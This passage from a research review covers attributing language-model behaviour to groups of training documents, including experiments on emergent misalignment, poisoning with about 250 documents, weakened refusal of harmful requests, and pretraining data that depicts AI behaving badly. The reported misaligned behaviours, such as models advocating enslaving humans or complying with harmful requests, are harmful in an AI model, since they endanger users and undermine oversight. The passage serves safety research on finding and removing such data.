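A linear datamodel gives each document a fixed contribution, regardless of which other documents are in the training set. Adding terms for pairs of documents, like the gradient-based terms of Heo and colleagues, is not enough to model a heavily duplicated fact. The documents that state such a fact interact in groups of every size, so there is one possible term for each subset of them.

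Heidari and colleagues show that such a function can still have a short description. They distinguish its *interaction degree*, the largest number of documents that appear together in one term, from its *rank*, the smallest number R of products needed to write it as

$$v(z) = \sum_{r=1}^{R} \prod_{j} (a_{rj} + b_{rj} z_j)$$

In the first curve, for example, each paraphrase closes the same share of the remaining gap, so the effect is 1 − Π(1 − 0.033zⱼ). This has degree 300 but rank 2, and 1,200 numbers are enough to write it down. If any one of 300 documents can supply each of the two facts in the harder Pangolin test, the theorem of Heidari and colleagues gives a degree of 600 but a rank of only 4. An S-shaped curve would need more than two products.

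A *tensor network datamodel* fits a low-rank function of this kind to the results of training runs. The CP version uses the sum of products above. The tensor train version multiplies a chain of small matrices, one for each document or group, and works best when interchangeable groups are next to each other in the chain.

The main experiment used small transformers that learned to chain three additions, such as adding 4, then 7, then 3. The training data consisted of 24 groups of examples, and each run included each group with probability one half. Every chain needed two steps that could be learned only from certain groups, with three interchangeable groups for each step. The third step was always in the training data. Heidari and colleagues fitted datamodels to 1,024 runs and tested them on new subsets, on the removal of all three groups for one step, and on the removal of a single group.

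| Datamodel | Unexplained share of variance | Error for joint removal, nats | Error for single removal, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups only | 0.92 | 3.70 | 0.56 |
| Linear | 0.67 | 2.74 | 1.18 |
| With all pairs | 0.35 | 2.13 | 0.96 |
| Kernel regression | 0.26 | 2.10 | 1.01 |
| Tensor network, CP | 0.09 | 1.94 | 0.78 |
| Tensor network, tensor train | 0.07 | 1.40 | 0.56 |

The linear datamodel predicted the effect of single removals less accurately than a formula that only counts the groups. It gives each group one weight, which can't be right both for removing one group while its two substitutes remain and for removing all three. The tensor train was the most accurate on joint removals. Its error of 1.40 nats was 62 percent lower than the counting formula's, but still sizable.

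The experimenters designed a version with 12 groups in which every step has a backup, so each group's leave-one-out effect is exactly zero. When they used these effects to recommend sets of four groups, only 10 percent of the sets contained everything a chain needed. The tensor train's first choices always did, but so did those of ordinary cubic and kernel regressions.

These experiments support the claim about rank, but only for a very clean kind of redundancy. Each interchangeable group contained just three identical examples, each used once in training, so they were closer to exact copies than to paraphrases. When each example has a half chance of being included, all three are missing in about one run in eight, or some 128 of 1,024 runs, which gives the datamodel direct evidence of what happens without them. With 300 paraphrases, a random half of the data would practically never leave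 out all of them. A low-rank function could describe what happens with none present, but it would have to extrapolate from the tiny differences between runs with 125 and 175 paraphrases, which chance variation would hide. Low rank therefore reduces the number of runs needed to learn an interaction only if the sampled subsets include cases where the interaction has a detectable effect.

Heidari and colleagues also tracked the interactions during training. They split arithmetic exercises into eight groups, trained models on all 256 combinations, and measured accuracy every two epochs. Interactions accounted for up to 66 percent of the variance during training and about 22 percent at the end. The two halves of the longest exercises reinforced each other around the time the models learned the task but were redundant by the end. An S-shaped curve would produce the same change from reinforcement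 to redundancy.

### Datamodels for language models, and what they cost

Pretraining a large language model thousands of times is prohibitively expensive, and Heidari and colleagues list the cost of retraining among the limitations of their own method. Most recent experiments on language models have therefore used fine-tuning. Meeus and colleagues fine-tuned 1,000 models, and Sun and colleagues used 10,000 random subsets to train their embeddings.

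In the experiment closest to this subject, Heidari and colleagues adapted a task that Huang and colleagues (2025) used to study out-of-context reasoning. The documents link people to sports and to kinds of music. Heidari's team divided them into ten groups, one for the sport and one for the music in each of five associations, and fine-tuned Qwen2-7B 96 times on 88 different combinations of these groups. Every run also included 80 fixed background documents.

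A linear datamodel explained 58 percent of the variance for new combinations, a datamodel with all pairs explained 57 percent, and a single tensor network explained 67 percent. The tensor network's advantage is modest compared with the variation between splits of the data, and all the splits reuse the same runs. Each group had four documents, so the experiment did not test hundreds of paraphrases. On a news classification task with 4,608 fine-tuning runs of a smaller model, simpler datamodels did better overall than tensor networks.

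Fine-tuning takes little enough compute to repeat many times, and these runs can show which fine-tuning documents caused a behavior. If the behavior came from pretraining, fine-tuning on the pretraining documents only shows how they affect an already trained model, which may differ from how they affected it during pretraining.

Small proxy models are another option. Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Coleman and colleagues in which small, briefly trained networks were good stand-ins for larger ones when selecting data. The poisoning attacks by Souly and colleagues took about 250 documents at every model size, which suggests that the number of documents behind an effect can carry over from small models to large ones. However, Ruis and colleagues found almost no correlation between the influence scores of a 7B and a 35B model. A proxy also has to show the out-of-context effect itself, so it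 is most useful for behaviors that appear in small models too.

Sampling in coarser units saves the most runs. The sport and music experiment needed fewer than a hundred runs because it had ten units, and a block of 300 paraphrases needs only a handful. In a real corpus, an investigator could sample whole websites, authors or batches of synthetic text. Sampling by website works well if most descriptions of Pangolin come from one site. But if 300 websites each carry one description, it is no better than sampling single documents, and detecting one of the websites with random halves takes 6.6 million runs on the first curve.

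## Finding the group when nobody knows it in advance

Additive scores, Newton steps and blocks in a datamodel all require someone to choose the group of documents first, so an investigator with an unfamiliar corpus has to start by proposing groups.

### Ways to propose a group

The easiest way to start is to group documents by source, because most corpora record each document's website, author, data set or generator, and sorting by these labels takes almost no computation. As with sampling by website, this works only if the members of the group share a source.

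Near-duplicate detection finds texts that share long runs of words, so it catches reposts and lightly edited copies but misses most paraphrases. A small margin between the two largest influence scores can also be a sign of near-duplicates. In semantic search, the investigator writes a sentence and retrieves the texts whose embeddings lie closest to it, so she has to guess the content first. Clustering the embeddings requires no guess and sorts the texts, mostly by subject, into thousands of candidate groups at once.

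Text similarity fails to find the group when documents share an implication but no wording. An answer that tells a driver to ignore a brake warning light reads much like one that tells him to have the brakes checked, and very little like bad advice about a job interview. Clustering by text would put the two brake answers together and separate the two pieces of bad advice. If bad advice of any kind changes the model in the same way, these clusters would split up the group that causes the change.

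Clustering by gradient avoids this in principle, because documents that push the parameters in the same direction have similar gradients whatever their wording. But gradients also reflect length, format and source. Investigators can instead look at directions in the model's internal activations, many of which correspond to recognizable behaviors.

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, used such directions to propose a group without naming a behavior first. They studied a late training stage of OLMo 2 7B, an open model, which trained the model to prefer one response over the other in each of 378,341 pairs. For a sample of user prompts, they took the model's replies from before and after this stage, ran both through the earlier model, and subtracted the average activations to get a direction representing the change in behavior. For each training pair, they got a direction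 by subtracting the rejected response's activations from the preferred response's. They then compared every prompt with every training pair in a sample and clustered the resulting table.

One cluster showed that the model had learned to put titles in bold. The model had also begun to answer some harmful requests, and another cluster linked these to training pairs in which the preferred response complied and the rejected response refused. Closer study showed that the model complied about 7 percent of the time when a harmful request was followed by a harmless instruction, such as a word limit. Before this training stage, it had almost always refused.

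To test the link, Xiao and Aranguri built a direction from 150 prompts that triggered the behavior, ranked all the training pairs by similarity to it, removed the top 30,000 (8 percent of the data) and retrained. Harmful replies fell by 63 percent. The ranking cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method. Xiao and Aranguri scored each pair separately, so a ranking of single documents can be useful even for an effect with many sources if the investigator removes a large group of top-ranked documents instead of reading the top 20.

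### The price of searching

When many groups are tested, each needs a higher score to stand out, because some will score highly by chance. With normally distributed scores and independent errors, a group of 300 documents named in advance had to average three standard errors above the background, or 0.17 standard deviations. Among 100,000 candidate groups, about one unrelated group will reach 4.3 standard errors by chance, so the real group must average about 0.25 standard deviations above the background. A group with a true average of 0.36 would exceed this threshold about 98 percent of the time.

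This is a low price. A single document needed 4.6 standard deviations to reach the top 20. Imperfect groups and correlated errors cost far more than the number of groups does:

| Search over candidate groups | Average score needed per relevant document, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 100,000 groups of 300 | 0.25 |
| A billion groups of 300 | 0.35 |
| 100,000 groups of 300, but only half the members are relevant | 0.49 |
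| 100,000 groups of 30, so the real group is split into ten | 0.78 |
| 100,000 groups of 300, with a correlation of 0.01 between members' errors | 0.49 |
| 100,000 groups of 300, with a correlation of 0.1 between members' errors | 1.4 |

The last two rows are a particular problem for clustering by gradient. An influence score is calculated from the document's gradient, so documents with similar gradients tend to have similar errors in their scores.

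The investigator still has to form the groups before looking at the scores. Ten million documents can form around 10¹⁴⁸⁵ groups of 300, and the highest-scoring group is the 300 documents with the highest individual scores. Those documents would average 4.2 standard deviations above the mean even if every score were noise.

### Emergent misalignment as a test case

*Emergent misalignment* is the tendency of a model to become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on narrow data. In the first known case, a model fine-tuned on insecure code advocated enslaving humans. Fine-tuning on bad medical, legal or financial advice has similar effects. The harmful replies concern subjects that the training examples never mention, and the effect comes from thousands of examples, so it resembles the inductive out-of-context effects more than Pangolin.

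Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, argue that tracing one harmful reply brings in too much of its wording. They keep the influence function but change the measurement. In place of the log-probability of a reply, they use

$$f_v(\theta) = v \cdot a(x; \theta)$$

where a(x; θ) is the model's internal activation on a text x and v is a direction that stands for a trait, such as being "evil". The score then estimates how much a training example strengthens the trait, whatever words express it.

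Kowal and colleagues also grouped the training data with a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks activations down into many features, each active on only some texts. The documents that activate a given feature form a candidate group. One of their queries was a reply that recommended a black-market weapon and mentioned identity checks, privacy and speech laws. For this reply, ordinary influence functions ranked groups about legal terms, tax relief and cooking highest. When the target was the trait instead, the top groups were about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime, and most of their influence came from the misaligned half of the data. In retraining experiments, removing the groups chosen by trait changed the model's behavior more than removing the groups chosen by ordinary influence.

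A much simpler method skips the gradients and multiplies each document's activation by v. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161 for influence functions. It worked well when the training data were close in subject to the test questions, but with a data set of flawed solutions to math problems, it sometimes failed completely to identify the harmful examples. Documents like these share an implication but no wording, so using a direction inside the model doesn't guarantee finding the group.

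### Documents that match a feature but don't produce the effect

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, extended the search to text like that used in pretraining. They fine-tuned four open models on harmful advice and on sound advice from the same field, then compared which features had become more active. Some of these features responded to villains, manipulation or attempts to bypass a model's restrictions. When they strengthened one of these features in a model fine-tuned only on sound advice, up to 62 percent of its replies became misaligned.

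Next, they ranked a million web documents by how strongly each activated these features. The top documents included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of coercive control and sarcastic opinion pieces. For some features, no topic accounted for more than a tenth of the strongest matches, so clustering by subject would not have found these groups.

The retrieved documents looked relevant, but fine-tuning on them did not reliably produce emergent misalignment. Vetter and colleagues had a language model clean up the web text while preserving its content and tone, and paired each document with a matching prompt. The most misaligned model trained on these pairs gave misaligned replies 4.6 percent of the time and was incoherent 32 percent of the time. When the language model used the same documents only as inspiration for new prompts and responses, misalignment reached 10.4 percent, with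 incoherence under 10 percent. Synthetic pairs based on random web documents produced 4.0 percent misalignment with the same model and settings.

The content of the retrieved documents therefore had some effect, but so did the question-and-answer format or the phrasing of model-written text. The experiment can't separate the effects of format and phrasing. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning may link the model's role as an assistant to a persona it already has, and that synthetic examples do this efficiently. If so, an investigator has to find two groups of documents, those that formed the persona and those that linked it to the assistant role.

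The experiment also doesn't show that the web documents formed the features. The models' real training data are not public, so the million documents are a substitute. A document can activate a feature without having helped create it, just as a story about Paris may not be where a model learned that Paris is in France. Removing or adding such documents during pretraining would test this directly, but Vetter and colleagues could not afford it.

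### Some bad advice matters more than the rest

Examples in a data set can produce an effect together without contributing equally. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. Afterward, about 45 percent of the model's replies to unrelated test questions were misaligned. They then removed a fifth of the examples and retrained, using 12 combinations of starting parameters and data order for each condition.

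| Examples removed | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | about 45% |
| 20% with the highest influence scores | about 40% |
| 20% with the lowest influence scores | almost 55% |

All the examples were bad advice, but it mattered which ones the model was trained on. Paulo and colleagues divided the data into ten bins by influence and trained on one bin at a time. The more influential bins generally produced more misalignment, even in the middle of the ranking. The misalignment rate was about 20 percentage points higher for the top bin than for a random tenth of the data, and about 20 points lower for the bottom bin. Repeating some of the remaining examples to keep the length of training constant barely changed the filtering results.

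This is good evidence that influence can be spread unevenly and that rankings of single documents can sometimes detect the differences. It doesn't show that a few examples cause the effect, because the data set is also highly redundant. Removing the top fifth left about eight ninths of the misalignment, and a random 5 percent of the data, some 300 examples, was enough to produce roughly the full rate.

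Removing the lowest-ranked examples from the full set increased misalignment, which suggests that they counteract it. But a model trained only on the 5 percent with the lowest scores still became misaligned, at a rate of about 20 percent, whereas the original model's replies were aligned more than 95 percent of the time. The same kind of example can therefore raise misalignment on its own and dilute it alongside stronger examples, so no fixed score for each document can describe both effects.

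The ranking also depended on the model. For two of the three data sets, scores from different models were sometimes negatively correlated, while scores from different training runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Scores from other models could still guide filtering, but usually less well. An investigator who uses a small model to propose groups for a larger one may therefore do better with broad groups than with a precise ranking.

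### When the most influential examples do no better than random ones

Other experiments have found influence scores much less useful. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. For four open models, they selected the 2.5 percent of fine-tuning examples with the highest influence scores for abstention and the 2.5 percent with the lowest. They deleted each set or doubled its weight, retrained with the data in the same order, and compared the results with those from making the same changes to random examples. Selecting examples by score had little reliable advantage over selecting them at random, and the effects were unstable and sometimes went in the wrong direction.

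In a second test, on refusing harmful requests, deleting random training examples weakened refusal more than deleting the examples that supposedly supported it. This happened on all five benchmarks of harmful requests. On one of them, HarmBench, the safety score fell from 0.841 to 0.825 without the supposedly helpful examples and to 0.806 without the random ones.

Luo and colleagues got a different outcome when they kept the selected prompts but rewrote the responses. The model abstained more when the new responses were abstentions and less when they were confident answers, and both changes usually had larger effects than rewriting random examples in the same way. Their explanation is that influence scores find the right places to intervene, but reweighting the original responses is a poor way to use those scores. Many of the selected prompts at both ends of the ranking involved unanswerable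 questions, but some of the responses did not abstain. Rewriting a response changes the direction of its gradient, while reweighting it changes only the gradient's size.

Substitution could also explain the weak effect of deletion, since the remaining 97.5 percent of the data may have contained many similar examples. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. Rewriting also adds a new group of examples that all teach the same behavior, so it measures what the model could learn from those prompts rather than where the original behavior came from.

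Part of the discrepancy may come from using influence functions to estimate the wrong quantity. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a small image classifier for which they could calculate the effects of changes almost exactly. Removing an example and increasing its weight produced different rankings, even without any approximation error. The linear approximation added further errors, which grew with the size of the change. A method can therefore correctly estimate the effects of small changes in weight and still choose the wrong examples to delete.

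Choosing training data by influence can also do worse than chance, as additive scores did for Llama in the experiment by Heo and colleagues. In *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better* (2026), a model trained on the examples with the highest raw scores solved 26.3 percent of grade-school math problems, compared with 38.9 percent for one trained on a random selection. All 1,000 top-scoring examples came from one of the two sources and had prompts of similar length. Selecting by influence within separate strata of the data raised accuracy to 55.3 percent, so the scores were useful once the selection had enough variety. *TAKE* (2026) notes that any method that takes the top-ranked examples ignores how similar they are to each other. This matters less for removal, where the goal is to find similar examples.

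### The removal test and its controls

These results show why a proposed group needs a direct test. The investigator trains one model on the full data and another without the group, as Berglund and colleagues did for Pangolin. She also needs two controls that remove the same number of documents, one choosing them at random and the other taking the top-ranked ones. She should train several models for each condition and, where possible, measure a log-probability.

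The random control shows how much of the change comes from having less data, and the top-ranked control tests the ranking. If removing the proposed group has a large effect and removing the top-ranked documents has no more effect than chance, the ranking has missed the group. If both removals have equally large effects, the top-ranked documents included enough of the sources, even if no single score was high. If neither has more effect than random removal, the group may be wrong or incomplete.

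Rosser and Lee (2026), in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, came close to this design. They first fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 harmless conversations, so they knew which examples a method should find. For each of several methods, they then removed the 6,000 examples it chose and retrained the model.

| How they chose the 6,000 examples to remove | Financial examples left | Misaligned replies |
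|---|---|---|
| No removal | 6,000 | 18.7% |
| At random | 2,981 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC influence scores | 1,751 | 12.2% |
| Similarity of activation changes | 1,942 | 6.1% |
| A *probe*, a classifier trained on activations | 1,417 | 2.7% |
| A language model that read each example | 163 | 0.0% |
| The true source labels | 0 | 0.0% |

Removing the known group eliminated the effect, while removing the examples with the highest influence scores worked only slightly better than removing examples at random. The activation method left more of the financial examples than EK-FAC did, yet the resulting misalignment rate was half as high. This fits the finding that some bad advice matters more than the rest, although a difference between two conditions can also be due to chance in training.

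Rosser and Lee applied the same methods to ordinary habits that OLMo 3 7B shows after fine-tuning, such as presenting both sides of an issue or telling users that their feelings are valid. They removed the top 10 or 25 percent of 25,000 examples. For most of the habits, no method clearly did better than random removal. Only about 0.2 percent of the examples combined "valid" with a word like "feelings", but removing the top 10 percent for the habit of validating feelings did not reduce it.

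Refusal of harmful requests was the exception. Targeted removal weakened it, and adding the top-ranked examples to a model trained only on programming problems restored it. The behavior that Xiao and Aranguri reduced by filtering also concerned harmful requests. Behaviors involving harmful requests may be easier to trace because the relevant examples form a recognizable group and few other examples can substitute for them.

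For the other habits, the programming problems alone were often enough. Rosser and Lee suggest that each habit either is spread thinly over all the data or was already part of an assistant persona that almost any fine-tuning brings out. They lean toward the persona explanation because the model had seen conversations with an assistant before this stage. Filtering worked somewhat better when they started from an earlier version of the model. In either case, the group that causes the behavior during fine-tuning may be most of the data set, with no smaller group to find.

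### Removing or adding a topic in pretraining

A topic is the easiest large group to propose, because a list of keywords can define it. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues asked whether models behave worse when their training data describe AI systems as dangerous. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, a keyword filter removed documents that discussed AI or described intelligent nonhuman characters negatively. These made up 9.3 percent of the pretraining documents, and other web text replaced them. The last two were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1 percent synthetic documents, which showed AI systems in high-stakes situations behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

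In the test, each model read a scenario and chose between an aligned and a misaligned action. The synthetic documents covered scenarios like those in 2,671 questions based on articles, but no scenarios like those in the 1,503 questions based on textbooks.

| Training data | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
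| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Synthetic documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Synthetic documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 40 to 6 percent on the textbook questions is strong evidence of a broad out-of-context effect, because no documents had been written for those scenarios. There were roughly 7.5 million documents about aligned AI, so a typical one can only have contributed a tiny amount by itself. The documents about misaligned AI had a much smaller effect, and only on the questions they were written for.

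After all four models had received the same fine-tuning and were prompted to be helpful and harmless, the model trained on aligned examples still made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text (9 percent compared with 34 percent). But the model trained on misaligned examples now also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. The effect of a group of documents on the model after pretraining therefore does not reliably predict its effect on the finished assistant.

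The filtering result shows that the topic matters, but not which documents on it matter. The filter also removed neutral and favorable discussion of AI. None of the four models was trained with an equal share of random or top-ranked documents removed instead. The error bars cover different wordings of the test questions, not repeated training runs.

EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* describes filtering another topic, biological risks, out of training data. The experimenters then fine-tuned the filtered models on 300 million tokens of papers about the subject. The models improved on a test of hazardous knowledge but remained noticeably worse than models trained without the filter, so the later text did not fully substitute for what the filter had removed.

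The missing controls would be expensive to run. Each run by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours on an H100 processor, or $50,000 at the $2.50 an hour that Xiao and Aranguri assume. One run for each of the four conditions in the removal test would cost $200,000, and 12 runs of each, as in the study of bad advice, would cost $2.4 million. A cheaper version could vary only the last 50 billion tokens of training, for perhaps $5,000 a run. Tice and colleagues found that adding documents about aligned AI at this stage alone produced most of the benefit. But a removal test like this would cover only the documents in the final stage, and the model could still have learned the same information from copies it saw earlier.
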